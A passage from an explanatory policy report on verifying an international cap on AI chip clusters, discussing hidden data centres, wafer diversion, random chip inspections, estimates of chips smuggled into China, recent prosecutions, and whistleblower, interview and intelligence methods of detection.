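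That remainder is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, which is as large as the remainder. The percentage implies that the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The remainder could also grow quickly, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

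All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot fully rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

### Testing the argument on a cap of 300 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the permitted cluster size falls, searches for hidden clusters will fail before controls on fabs do. They think a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. A violator who needed fewer or simpler chips might need only a smaller fab, but it would still be easier to find than the cluster it supplied. They do not estimate how small a working fab could be.

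Their argument holds up well for a cap of 300 H100s. A cluster just over the cap draws about 0.3 MW and fits into three or four shipping containers. Even a cluster 30 times that size would draw less than 10 MW. A fab that made only 300 chips would need very few wafers but nearly every kind of machine that a large fab uses, so it could not fit into a few containers with today's technology.

Diversion from declared fabs is a bigger weakness in production controls than secret fabs, though. At 38 working H100-sized dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, eight diverted wafers would yield about 300 dies. Koopmanschap and Barten say that tracking and transfer controls remain effective at low limits because auditors follow each chip individually, but they concede that low limits make it easier to steal enough chips in transit. Low limits also make it easier to take enough wafers out of the fab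 before anyone registers their chips.

A violator may not need new chips. If a million existing chips are unaccounted for, they could fill more than 3,300 clusters of 300. Barnett therefore considers new chips much easier to track than existing ones, and warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if controls on new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. In practice some chips would escape the controls, so the search would have to continue. Small sites could also train a model together, so a hidden cluster within the cap might still be part of a violation.

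Random inspections of registered chips would be less affected by a low cap. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes asking owners to produce chips chosen at random. To be 90% sure of noticing that 10,000 chips are missing from a million, inspectors would have to check

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 229 chips.

Inspectors would have to check about 153,500 chips to notice 300 missing from a register of 20 million. At the CNAS estimate of $200 per chip, that would cost about $31 million plus staff and offices, a modest sum for a treaty body. The checks can't find chips that were never registered, and smugglers may already have moved hundreds of thousands of those.

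### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes hardware in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for claims that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. The share of smuggling that becomes public is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates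 for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Researchers at CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 169,000 for that year. ChinaTalk later calculated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its dealer model on the same work, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be. Both 2024 estimates are well above what CNAS expected in its 2023 paper. It guessed then that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips would reach China that year, and expected a determined effort to bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year.

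Market and customs data can also point to undeclared chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries classify and value trade differently, so such a gap is a reason to investigate but can't establish how many chips were smuggled.

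Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about individual schemes. In the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, prosecutors allege a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, with $510 million worth arriving in April and May 2025. One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers for a US inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

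On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a California business owner, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes a route through Malaysia and Singapore and false paperwork about the final destination. A month earlier, prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of NVIDIA's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Lui allegedly shipped the servers in 2023 and 2024, so a buyer could have completed several training runs before the arrest.

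Physical counts can reveal missing chips sooner. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China. Some chips also change hands before there is any export to record. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

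### When the technical evidence is ambiguous

Suppose satellite images show an unmarked warehouse with air-cooled chillers, and the utility reports a steady load of 1 MW. The building could be a cold store or an illegal cluster. More images may not settle which it is, but someone who works there could. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to verify an agreement, and they have doubts about all three.

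A whistleblower can reveal a site that nobody suspected, or say what is inside one that inspectors already suspect. To recognize undeclared activity, employees have to know what their employer has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read some of the declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that managers cannot easily silence them. Rewards and anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward. An accusation may still be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors would want details they can check, such as a delivery date or a room number.

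Inspectors could interview workers without waiting for someone to come forward. They could ask an electrician, a guard and a network engineer the same narrow questions about the warehouse and look for contradictions. Contradictions would justify a closer look but would not prove a violation, because honest people misremember. Experienced liars could also avoid contradictions by agreeing on a story. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

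Both methods work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A person with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to a chip's masks, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. But a cluster of a few hundred chips might need only a handful of trusted technicians. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a large project needs, though people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

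Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspected country's consent. They might intercept messages about the warehouse or recruit someone inside it. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But an agency may refuse to reveal its sources, so other governments have to decide whether to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on rivals such as the United States and China to watch each other.

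A challenge inspection, in which one party demands access to a suspected site, is the most direct way to check it. Baker and colleagues treat such inspections as a supplement because inspectors first need to know where to look. They add that hiding a site from one detection method may expose it to another. For example, a government that put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with the relevant experience, whose staff could then report it.

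North Korea's nuclear programme is an example of how these sources can work together. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but did not show how much plutonium it had. American satellite images then pointed to two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got to measure how much plutonium it had, but the refusal was a clear violation that other governments could respond to.

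Speed would matter more for clusters than for buried waste or fabs. A violator could not move a fab before inspectors arrived, but could load a few containers of chips onto lorries overnight. Inspectors would therefore want satellites or guards watching the exits from the moment they asked for access.
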